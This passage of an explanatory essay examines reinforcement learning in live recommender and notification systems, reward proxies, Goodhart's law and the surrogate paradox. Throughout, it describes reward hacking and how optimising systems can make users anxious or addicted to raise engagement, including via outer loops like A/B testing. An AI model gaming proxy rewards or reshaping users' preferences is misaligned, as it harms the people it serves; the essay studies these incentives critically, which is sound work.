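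The estimates had a serious weakness. Someone who ignores notifications on weekdays and opens them at weekends will produce long runs of both, even if no notification ever influences the next. Twitter's records couldn't separate this from real habituation, because the old system had hardly varied what it did at random. The researchers therefore guessed what fraction of the pattern was causal, called it κ, and tried several values on live users for 33 days. The comparison was with an existing rule that sent only notifications above a hand-tuned score:

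| Policy | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, usual daily limit | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
| Send everything, limit raised by 2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| RL, κ = 0.2, limit raised by 2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| RL, κ = 0.4, usual limit | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |
| RL, κ = 0.6, limit raised by 1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% |

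O'Brien and colleagues present the κ = 0.2 version as the best, since it sent fewer notifications and still gained daily users. That seems fair, and here planning ahead made the product less of a nuisance. But the largest gain in daily users came from sending everything, so a manager who looked only at that measure after 33 days would have chosen the most intrusive policy. The number of people who kept notifications switched on didn't change significantly under any policy, perhaps because people switch them off too rarely for a change to show up in a month.

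### Bringing people back to Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has gone further by optimising for return visits directly. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) defines the objective as minimising the time between the end of one visit and the start of the next.

Kuaishou's RL system chooses videos indirectly, by weighting the predictions of eight existing models. These models predict how the user will react to each candidate video, for instance by watching for a long time, liking it or following its maker. The system's action is a set of eight weights, each between 0 and 4, for combining those predictions into a score, and the app shows the six videos with the highest scores. Facebook's staff set weights like these by hand, but Kuaishou's system sets new ones for each request, based on a state that includes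 the user's age, gender, location and behaviour over the previous three requests.

The training combines the two approaches described above. One network, the critic, learns a value function for the time until future returns. Another, the actor, sets the weights, and training shifts it towards weights that the critic predicts will bring the user back sooner. Because the return time is observed only once per visit, Cai and colleagues also reward watch time and interactions during the visit.

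Cai and colleagues compared the system on live users with a standard method for tuning the weights without RL. After about 100 days, the system's lead settled at 0.45% more app openings and 0.2% more daily users, with a 0.053% gain in next-day retention. These effects are small, but the researchers consider 0.1% more daily users statistically significant at Kuaishou's size, and the company deployed the system fully. Carroll's claim that recommender systems have switched to optimising long-term engagement is therefore true of at least one very large app. The researchers don't report which weights the policy learned to raise, so readers can't tell whether people came back because the videos were better or because they were harder to stop watching.

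### Games that adjust their difficulty

Electronic Arts, a video-game publisher, planned across a player's whole time in a game. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) tested the method in a mobile puzzle game where players line up three matching items, and described it in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*.

The state is the player's level and the number of attempts at it so far. The action is the choice of starting board. The game generates each board from one of 100 random seeds, and on one level the easiest seed gave players a 75% chance of winning while the hardest gave them 15%. The reward is the number of rounds played before the player quits or finishes the game. For each state,

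expected rounds = 1 + w(1 − q₁)R₁ + (1 − w)(1 − q₂)R₂

where w is the chance of winning, q₁ and q₂ are the chances of quitting after a win and after a loss, and R₁ and R₂ are the rounds expected from the next level and from another attempt at this one. The company estimated the quitting rates from play records, counting a week without play as quitting. It then solved for the best w by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the game and works back. This is planning in an MDP, but the software doesn't learn by trial and error, so calling it RL would be a stretch.

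Expected rounds are linear in w, so the best choice is normally either the easiest board allowed or the hardest. Suppose a player who doesn't quit will play 40 more rounds after a win and 42 after a loss, because a loss adds attempts, and 2% of players quit after winning. If only 3% quit after losing a first attempt, the expected number of further rounds is 0.97 × 42 = 40.7 after a loss and 0.98 × 40 = 39.2 after a win, so the system deals the hardest board. By the tenth attempt, perhaps 15% quit after a loss. The expected number after a loss is then only 35.7, so the system deals the easiest board. The system therefore makes winning easier when it predicts that another loss is too likely to make the player quit.

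Xue and colleagues required the adjustment to be invisible, since players who noticed it would feel less of a sense of achievement. Players played 4.4% to 7.9% more rounds with the system than with random boards, and spent 4.4% to 9.0% more time playing, depending on the phone platform and the phase of the test. Revenue didn't change significantly. In a later randomised trial in another free-to-play game, Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2023) found that an easier round reduced purchases during that round, but easier play increased retention and spending over time. A system that counted only the current round's sales would have learned to make the game harder.

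### Recommenders that generate their suggestions

The newest systems use a design taken from chatbots. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's OneRec, which represents each video as a sequence of three codes, from coarse to fine. A transformer generates the codes for the next videos much as a language model generates words. This one model replaces the usual stages of candidate selection and ranking. Engineers first train it to predict what users watch next, then apply RL, with a separate reward model scoring the recommended videos.

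At the time of that report, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main app and its lighter version, and raised the time people spent in them by 0.54% and 1.24%, respectively. Those figures are for the whole redesign, so they don't show how much RL contributed. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) lists "potential reward hacking due to proxy reward signals" among the problems of relying on reward models alone. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the outcome it stands for. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to Kuaishou's shopping services, where the ranking model provides the reward. That system serves over 400 million people a day.

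These systems may plan very little, even though they are trained with RL. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec and similar systems learn to match their reward model rather than optimise long-term reward. If the reward model predicts a user's reaction to the next few videos, the RL maximises that reaction, much like a bandit algorithm with an unusually large set of options.

Agreement with a reward model doesn't guarantee engagement either. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports two live tests of a generative recommender. Ordinary RL training produced no statistically significant gain. A version that limited the training to cases where the reward model seemed reliable gained 0.43% on one engagement measure and 0.35% on a stricter one. The tests ran at different times against different controls, so the comparison is only suggestive.

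Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, uses a language model to suggest searches on its homepage and updates it by RL every day, with clicks as the reward. According to *AIGQ* (2026), the daily updates raised the click rate in a ten-day test, and the whole system raised seven-day retention by 3.73% in a thirty-day test. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method used at Pinterest, where people collect images, that also rewards recommendations for the engagement they lead to later. Pinterest tested it on 1.5% of homepage traffic for three to four weeks and found significant gains in engagement and retention. Rewarding later effects does not by itself make a system full RL.

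Google, Twitter, Kuaishou and Taobao have all disclosed some use of RL on live users, and Ie and colleagues cite an earlier account of several applications at Facebook. Publication is voluntary, so a company's silence doesn't show whether it uses RL. Each paper also describes a system at one time, so the 2019 experiment doesn't establish how YouTube ranks videos today. The published live tests of SlateQ, Twitter's notifications and Kuaishou's return visits measured behaviour and did not include asking users whether they were better off.

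### Why long horizons are hard

The simplest obstacle is noise. If a user opens the exercise app on 30% of evenings, the number of opens has a standard deviation of 0.46 for one evening and about 2.5 for 30 evenings, even if the evenings are independent. The app therefore needs 30 times as many users to detect an effect of the same size in the monthly total. Cai and colleagues add that people return to Kuaishou for reasons unrelated to its videos, such as weekends and news events. They therefore divide the actual time to return by the predicted time, and train separate policies for very active and less active users so that the very active users don't dominate.

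It is also hard to trace a long-term change in a user's behaviour back to one recommendation. In *PrefRec*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) propose asking people which of two histories of a user's behaviour looks better, then training a reward model on the answers. A history of rising activity counts as the better one, so the method provides more frequent feedback but still rewards more use, whether or not more use is good.

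Delayed feedback makes training unstable. Kuaishou learns when a user came back only hours or days later, and by then the policy has changed, so the data describe an older one. Value learning adds another problem because it corrects one estimate with another. If a rarely tried action is rated too high by chance, the maximum in the Q-learning update selects it and passes the error back to earlier states. Ie and colleagues reduced the instability by computing their targets from a frozen copy of the network that they updated periodically. Cai and colleagues gave less weight to data that differed too much from what the current policy would do, and they left a leading RL algorithm out of their live comparison because its training was unstable.

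In their simulation, a basic version that counted only the next return brought users back after 2.00 days on average. Counting later returns too, with γ at 0.9, reduced this to 1.96 days, and adding the techniques for noise, delay and instability reduced it to 1.89. More of the improvement came from those techniques than from the longer horizon.

Real systems plan over fairly short periods. O'Brien and colleagues write that the right discount factor for Twitter may be very close to 1, since the company cares whether someone is still a user in a year, but that such a value is hard to measure and optimise. Kuaishou found that a discount factor of 0.95 per visit worked best. At that rate, a visit fourteen visits from now counts about half as much as the next one. For somebody who opens the app once a day, a visit six months away counts about one ten-thousandth as much, so this measure would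 barely penalise a policy that slowly wore its users out.

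## The reward: what is measured and what it misses

With a longer horizon, the reward is still whatever the company already counts, added up over more time. If opens are a poor guide to whether people exercise, a system that plans a month ahead will collect more opens without necessarily getting anyone to exercise more.

### What companies can measure

Most rewards come from a few signals, which differ in delay (how long the signal takes to arrive), density (how many of the system's actions produce a usable signal) and what they can't measure.

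| Signal | Typical delay | Density | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click or open | Seconds to an hour | One result for every item or message | Whether the person was glad afterwards |
| Watch time | Minutes | One result for every video played | Whether the person was enjoying it or just couldn't stop |
| Reaction, such as a like or a comment | Seconds to minutes | A small share of views | What the silent majority thought, and whether a comment was friendly |
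| Thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply | Seconds to minutes | A small share of replies | Mistakes the user didn't notice |
| Next-day return | One day | One result per user per day | Why the person came back, and which item was responsible |
| Purchase | Minutes to weeks | Rare | Whether the person regretted it |

Companies tend to use fast, plentiful signals because slow, rare ones make learning difficult. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, measured this difficulty in simulations of contextual bandits. When the reward arrived 14 days late, the bandit had not settled on a good policy after 60 days. They also compared two rewards that favoured exactly the same choices, one observed after every action and the other after one action in ten. Both led to the best policy when the bandit trained on a complete log, but when it had to learn as it went, it did far better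 early on with the denser reward.

Users take longer to return than the table suggests. In the data behind *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019), they came back after 5.18 days on average and 17 days at most, so a next-day measure would count many eventual returns as failures.

People rate few replies, so companies often train a reward model to predict the ratings that people would have given. Meta has done something similar with "Love" reactions on chatbot messages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from person to person, and warns that a policy may learn to exploit the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers.

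### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once somebody optimises it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

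Suppose the company behind the exercise app gives each user the same type of message every evening for 90 days, chosen at random at the start, and then checks who is still exercising:

| Message | Open rate | Still exercising after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Reminder | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Streak warning | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The ranking by exercise is the reverse of the ranking by opens. Perhaps people come back after a warning because they fear losing a streak, and those who eventually lose it give up altogether.

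The better the app optimises opens, the more harm it does. Researchers call the strength of this search for reward "optimisation pressure". If the app sends warnings, praise and reminders to equal numbers of users, the open rate is 22% and 38% of users are still exercising at the end. If it has partly learned which message gets the most opens, and sends warnings to 50% of users, praise to 30% and reminders to 20%, the open rate rises to 24% and the share still exercising drops to 36%. If it sends everybody warnings, both figures are 30%. For an app with a million users, perfect optimisation would leave about 83,000 fewer people exercising than choosing messages at random.

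Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition of when this can happen. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies, A and B, such that

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

where J is the expected total reward. Switching from reminders to warnings fits: opens go up and exercise goes down.

The definition is so strict that a proxy can fail it even if it ranks every message correctly. Suppose the open rates had been 0.30 for the reminder, 0.20 for praise and 0.15 for the warning, the same order as for exercise. Choosing between the reminder and the warning by coin flip would then get more opens than sending everybody praise (0.225 against 0.20), but fewer people would still be exercising at the end (0.375 against 0.40). An app could therefore do harm on its way to the best policy, even though sending everybody the reminder is best by both measures.

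Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If software can adjust its probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. If the software has to choose from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither gives them all the same score nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the second result, which fails if the policies differ along only one dimension. With two messages, for example, a proxy that distinguishes between them ranks all possible mixes either correctly or backwards.

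These theorems are about what could go wrong. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hacking is far from certain even when a reward is hackable. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately trained software on flawed proxies and saw hacking in five of nine cases. In some experiments the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then suddenly collapsed, so good early results don't show that a proxy is safe.

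*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to how a company would judge a product. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under an existing "base" policy, and hacking occurs if a policy trained on that proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. This threshold seems more useful in practice because it ignores harmless cases where the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two policies is better, but both policies improve on the base policy.

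Adding the true outcome to the reward doesn't always solve the problem if the proxy stays in. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward, M, for reaching a goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designers also reward the agent with M/20 for every step it spends at a stepping stone to the goal, it maximizes its reward by staying there forever. Opening an exercise app is a stepping stone to exercise, and watch time plays a similar role in Kuaishou's reward for return visits.

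### The surrogate paradox

A natural way to check a proxy is to see whether the users who score well on it also do well on the outcome. The exercise app would pass this check. Suppose the company looks at how 300 users responded to their first message and where they were 90 days later:

| Message | Opened, still exercising | Opened, stopped | Ignored, still exercising | Ignored, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
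| Praise | 16 | 4 | 24 | 56 |
| Reminder | 12 | 3 | 33 | 52 |
| Streak warning | 18 | 12 | 12 | 58 |
| All | 46 | 19 | 69 | 166 |

Of the 65 people who opened the message, 71% were still exercising, compared with 29% of those who ignored it. Across users, the correlation between opening and still exercising is about +0.35. But the message with the most opens leaves the fewest people exercising, so an engineer who relied on this correlation could easily mistake opens for a good proxy.

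Both facts can be true because keen people open messages and also keep exercising. The correlation mostly reflects differences between people, which the app can't change by picking a different message. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when people who score higher on a stand-in measure tend to have better outcomes, but an action that raises the measure makes outcomes worse.

Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for hiring local professionals, propose a simple check for the paradox. The company sends messages at random, then calculates the average proxy and average outcome for each message and the rank correlation between these averages. The correlation is +1 if both averages put the messages in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If it is clearly negative, the company should not use the proxy, while a positive correlation only means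 that the proxy is worth testing on live users.

The researchers first tried the check on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. The messages' true success rates ran from 10% to 30%, and the researchers built a proxy that gave the biggest artificial boost to the worst message. The proxy's correlation with the outcome was +0.77 across users but −1.0 across messages. Optimising the proxy selected the worst message, whose success rate was 50% below that of random choice and 67% below that of the best message. In a control version, the boost favoured the best message, and optimising the proxy selected it. The correlation across messages rose to +1.0, while the correlation across users was almost the same as before, at +0.80. The user-level correlation was therefore nearly useless for telling a good proxy from a bad one.

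They also produced the paradox in public data on forest types. They used a classifier's confidence in each type as the proxy and gave rare types extra weight in training, a common fix for unbalanced data. With moderate extra weight, the policy was already 27% less accurate than always making the best single guess, yet the usual check, the correlation across individual cases, was still +0.32. The new check, the correlation across types, had fallen to +0.21 but became negative only with more weight. It did better than the usual check but would still have detected this failure late.

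The live test used about five push notifications, sent at random over several weeks. The outcome was whether the user made a purchase, booking or similar commitment within 30 days, while the system's existing reward was a same-day signal. The signal correlated positively with the outcome across users, but the correlation across messages was about −0.8, so the system was learning to favour the messages that did worst. Measuring the signal over a longer period made the correlation across messages positive.

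Lee and colleagues stress that this estimate has a wide confidence interval, and they call the live test an "anecdote". With only five messages, two unrelated rankings would still show a correlation of −0.8 or lower about one time in fifteen. The synthetic results show that the paradox can make the usual check give the wrong result, and the live result suggests but does not prove that this happened in a real product.

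Thumbtack ran a follow-up test with a reward chosen using the check. A LinUCB bandit chose among five messages, while 10% of the traffic still got random ones. The random traffic again suggested that a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked from the middle to the bottom after 25 days, but the messages performed so similarly that this ranking was unreliable. In the one group of users for whom the messages clearly differed, the trained policy did 43% better than random assignment. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers label it an exploratory subgroup finding.

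The overall effect on the business was null. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages being too similar for the users who produced most of the conversions. This is plausible, since no reward can make interchangeable messages perform differently. But they did not randomly assign users to the old or new reward, so there is no direct evidence that switching rewards improved the outcome.

### Users who do what they would rather not

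The company behind the exercise app has a separate outcome to check. Many entertainment products don't, so their companies may treat time spent as the benefit itself. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can fail users even if a company's only aim is to make them happy, because people don't always want to watch what they watch. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away.

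Their model divides a user's decisions between an impulsive "system 1" and a "system 2" that represents what the person wants on reflection. Each video has a probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness", of appealing to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. After each video, there is also a probability q that system 2 is still interested. While it is, each video is worth v on average. Watching a video also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

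On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) videos and then watches another p/(1 − p) on impulse. So

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and the user stays away altogether if the net benefit would be negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, some possible products look like this:

| q | p | Videos per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
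| 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two products have equally long sessions, but one is worth ten to the user and the other is worth nothing. A company that sees only session length can't tell them apart. If it makes the first product more moreish, sessions double in length while the benefit falls from five to zero. If p rises to 0.85, the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the version with the longest sessions always gives the user a net benefit of zero.

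How well maximising session length serves users depends on what content is available. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, it comes close to maximising benefit. When the two goals conflict, the content that maximises engagement must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second can happen without any impulsiveness, as when a series of long instructional videos keeps somebody watching who would have been better off with one short video.

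The model also assumes that users correctly predict how much they will get out of a typical visit, and that using the product doesn't change them. The argument is theoretical and uses no data, so it can't show how many real products resemble potato chips.

### Rewards that leave something out

A company could respond by measuring more things. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if the reward still omits something that matters. In one example, a recommender's designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by requiring the squares of the four numbers to add up to no more than 100. The reward counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, because they are easier to measure.

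Suppose the recommender starts with a chronological feed that scores 1, 1, 7 and 7:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because revenue and the quality of engagement had received too little attention in the feed. After the midpoint, further shifts towards them do more harm than good, but the reward keeps rising. A company that tested the system early would see a real improvement and might reasonably decide to continue.

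Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions, total value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designers leave out of the reward. The things people value must compete for limited resources, so that increasing one eventually means reducing another, and these trade-offs must get worse the further they go. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low, and the system must keep optimising the same reward to the limit.

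Real products don't always meet these conditions. Leaving out a quality may do no harm if it doesn't compete with the measured ones, and a company can stop at the midpoint or change the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly changing the reward can keep improving the total value if the system moves slowly enough for people to notice what is being lost. But someone has to monitor the omitted qualities, and companies usually omit them because they are hard to measure.

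### When behaviour is good evidence

Companies have a good reply to some of this. Behaviour is often better evidence than what people say. A user might tell the exercise app that she runs at six every morning, while her records show that she runs at eight. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does. And people will presumably stop using a product if they regret using it, so a company that rewards retention should learn to avoid whatever they regret.

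Some models support the argument about retention. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) assumes that people visit less and less, and eventually leave, if recommendations are persistently poor. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) finds that optimising engagement can leave users much worse off, but that a sufficiently patient platform can achieve nearly the best possible engagement and user benefit at once. The platform does this by mixing niche items with popular ones early on to learn what each person likes. That result holds as the discount factor approaches 1, and Kuaishou's best setting was 0.95 per visit.

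There is much less evidence from real products. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms reported that predictions from at least one of their models of users' survey answers about individual items correlated with long-term retention. Predictions for other surveys did not, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform defined retention. According to the report, no clear public evidence on the question was known.

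The model of impulsive users helps show when retention works. Suppose Ana and Ben use the first product in the table, with v = 2 and q = 0.8, and Ana has better things to do (W = 1.5) than Ben (W = 1). At p = 0, each watches five videos per session, and the net benefit is 2.5 for Ana and 5 for Ben. If the company raises p to 0.7, Ana quits and Ben watches 7.3 videos. The average session among active users has grown, but the total has fallen from 10 videos to 7.3, so a company that counts everybody will notice its mistake. If it raises p only to 0.6, retention is perfect and the total rises to 13, but Ana's net benefit drops to 0.25 and Ben's to 3.5.

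Retention therefore falls when a product is worse than the alternative for a noticeable number of people, but not when it has got worse and is still just worth using. It works best as a measure when people can tell that a product is bad for them, have somewhere else to go and leave soon enough for the company to work out why. People sometimes keep using a product even though they would be no worse off without it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. Those people were no less happy, and some seemed happier.

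For the exercise app, rewarding 90-day retention would correct the mistake about streak warnings only if people who stop exercising also stop opening the app. Someone who no longer exercises but opens the app for ten seconds every night to protect a streak would still count as a success.

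## Why changing the user can raise the reward

If anxious users open the exercise app more often, full RL can raise the reward by making people anxious. This takes little planning, as a fuller example shows.

### A message that loses tonight and wins later

Suppose every user of the exercise app is either calm or anxious:

- A calm user opens praise with probability 0.5 and a streak warning with probability 0.4.
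- Each warning has a 0.2 probability of making a calm user anxious from the next evening on.
- An anxious user opens any message with probability 0.9 and stays anxious.

The reward is still 1 for an open and 0 otherwise. A bandit compares the expected immediate rewards for calm users, 0.5 for praise and 0.4 for a warning, and sends praise. It leaves these users calm except when it occasionally sends a warning to explore.

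Full RL also counts later opens, discounted by γ per step. The discounted total for an anxious user is 0.9 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² + … = 0.9/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9. For a calm user who always gets praise, it is 0.5/(1 − γ), or 5.

Call the value of a calm user who always gets warnings W. It consists of tonight's expected open plus the discounted value of tomorrow, when the user is anxious with probability 0.2 and still calm with probability 0.8:

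W = 0.4 + γ[0.2 × 0.9/(1 − γ) + 0.8W]

Solving for W gives

W = [0.4 + 0.18γ/(1 − γ)]/(1 − 0.8γ)

With γ at 0.9, this is (0.4 + 1.62)/0.28, or about 7.2. That is more than 5.0, so RL sends warnings. After ten evenings, 89% of users are anxious, and the open rate is approaching 90%.

To find where the switch happens, set W greater than 0.5/(1 − γ) and multiply both sides by (1 − γ)(1 − 0.8γ):

0.4(1 − γ) + 0.18γ > 0.5(1 − 0.8γ)

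This simplifies to 0.18γ > 0.1, so warnings yield more reward whenever γ is above 5/9, or about 0.56. At that discount factor, an open four evenings from now counts for about a tenth of an open tonight, so the system needs to look only a few evenings ahead. Even a system that counted three evenings equally and ignored later ones would start with a warning, because that gets 1.56 expected opens, against 1.50 for praise throughout.

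### The same numbers can describe harm or help

The same model could describe users who form an exercise habit instead of becoming anxious. Users without the habit like warnings a little less than praise, but one warning in five gets them into the habit, and from then on they open the app nearly every evening. The reward and transition probabilities are the same as before, so RL sends the same messages, even though many people would call the first policy manipulative and the second one good coaching.

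*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of systems that change what a user wants. A recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he hates until they turn him into a conspiracy theorist and he wants more. A digital personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She hates the nudges until one gets her to work out, and then she is glad of them.

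Both examples use the same scores. At first, the person gives the system 10 for doing nothing and −100 for intervening. After the first intervention changes them, they give it −100 for doing nothing and 100 for intervening. Over three steps, intervening every time totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing every time totals 30. A system that maximises the total therefore intervenes, converting Bob and getting Diana off the couch.

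No general rule based only on these numbers can make the system both help Diana and leave Bob alone. Even helping Diana is debatable, since she may have every right to spend an evening on the couch.

### Drift without planning

Suppose instead that calm users open warnings with probability 0.55. The bandit then sends warnings too, because 0.55 is more than 0.5. After ten evenings it has made 89% of users anxious, just as RL did, and the open rate has risen from 55% to 86%. The bandit chose each message to maximize that evening's opens and gave no weight to later ones, so the change in users was a side effect.

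Shortening the horizon (how far ahead the system counts rewards) would therefore fix the original example but not this one. Sometimes a longer horizon is better. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less, so only a system that ignores future rewards would choose it. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

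Carroll and colleagues use three effects to explain why researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. A longer horizon lets a system learn kinds of influence that take many steps. It also gives the system time to make up the reward it loses while changing someone, as with the warnings that reduce opens tonight. But it can also take into account long-term losses that a short horizon leaves out. A company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might end up rewarding the system for getting users into addictive habits instead.

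They also prove that, in simple models where the user can change only once, predictably and permanently, a system that maximises reward over a long enough period will always cause the change if the average long-run reward after it is higher than the best average without it. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the exercise app, where the change is random, but the average there is also higher after the change, at 0.9 opens per evening compared with 0.5 without it.

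### Control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a formal test for whether a system gains by acting through a particular variable, such as the user's state. They start from a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. It contains the system's decision, the reward and the other relevant variables. For the exercise app, the important part is

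messages → user state → later opens

There is also an arrow straight from the messages to the opens, because people respond to a message whatever state they are in.

Their question is whether the system's reward depends on its effect on the user's state, separately from everything else it does. Let U be the reward, X the variable in question and d some alternative decision. U with the subscript X_d is the reward the system would get if it kept to its best policy but X turned out as it would have under d. There is an "instrumental control incentive" on X if, for every optimal policy and some such d,

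E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

In the original two-state example, always sending warnings is worth 7.2. Suppose the app keeps sending warnings but the user stays calm, as they would under praise. The warnings are then worth only 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.0, less than the 5.0 from praise, so their whole advantage comes from making the user anxious.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when arrows lead from the decision to that variable and on to the reward. In their example, a system recommends posts to maximise clicks, and the posts also influence the user's opinions. The system might get more clicks by stirring up strong emotions if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. It has no control incentive on the opinions the user held beforehand, since it can't change them.

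*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) argues that an earlier definition overstates the incentives that shape a system's behaviour, because it counts things that the system would benefit from controlling but can't affect.

The system's records need not include the variable. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other saw friends in the cover photos. The recommender has identical data on them, but they will react differently to an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's hidden opinions to the diagram, with an arrow from each recommendation to the opinions that follow it. The exercise app can likewise gain reward from users' anxiety without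 measuring it, as long as its records show that people open more messages after warnings.

The test uses only the arrows, so it shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. It also excludes side effects by design. If the reward counts only tonight's opens, no arrow leads from tomorrow's anxiety to the reward, so the bandit that sends warnings at 0.55 has no control incentive on anxiety, even though it makes nearly everyone anxious.

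Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition to catch such cases. Under it, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person develop differently than if the system had done nothing. This definition seems more useful for a consumer product, because anxiety is just as bad for users when it is caused by accident. Its weakness is that "doing nothing" can be hard to define. For the exercise app, it could mean sending no messages, but its meaning is much less clear for a social media feed, which has to show posts in some order.

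### How an outer loop can restore the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same problem in terms of a system's data. Machine learning usually assumes that a system's outputs don't affect its future inputs. When they do, the paper calls the resulting change in those inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". A news recommender can cause it by changing what its readers like, or by driving some readers away so that the remaining ones are easier to predict. The shift isn't always bad. A good collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who hear it have fewer collisions.

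Short-sighted systems would seem to have no use for such shifts, because the benefits come later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, playing against its own previous choice. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. The programs learned with a discount factor of 0, which counts only the immediate reward, so they should have defected every time. With a basic learning method, they almost always did.

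The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, a method for tuning learning systems. It trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The outer loop was only supposed to find a good learning rate, but with large populations the programs often learned to cooperate. Programs that had been cooperating scored well because their earlier choices had raised their current rewards, so the outer loop copied them. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it showed that a system designed to ignore future rewards had learned to act in ways that increased them.

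The researchers also tested a remedy that rotated the programs through different copies of the game, so that the benefits of each program's choices went to the next program. Cooperation then usually fell nearly to the level without an outer loop.

Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A program that tends to repeat its actions collects most of its data on cooperation in rounds that follow cooperation. In those rounds scores are higher whichever action it takes, so it overestimates the value of cooperating.

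The exercise app could make the same mistake. Suppose it has no record of who is anxious and usually sends each user the same message as the evening before. After ten evenings in the original example, users who have been getting warnings open about 85% of them, while users who have been getting praise open 50%. A bandit that compared tonight's opens would rate warnings as more effective, even though any calm user is more likely to open praise.

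A/B testing is also an outer loop. Suppose the app's bandit has correctly learned to send praise, and a manager tests it against a version that always sends warnings. Over 30 days, the warnings average 24.5 opens per user and the praise averages 15. The warnings trail for the first three days and lead from the fourth, so a week-long test would be enough to select them. The test therefore favours the version that changes its users, even though neither version plans ahead.

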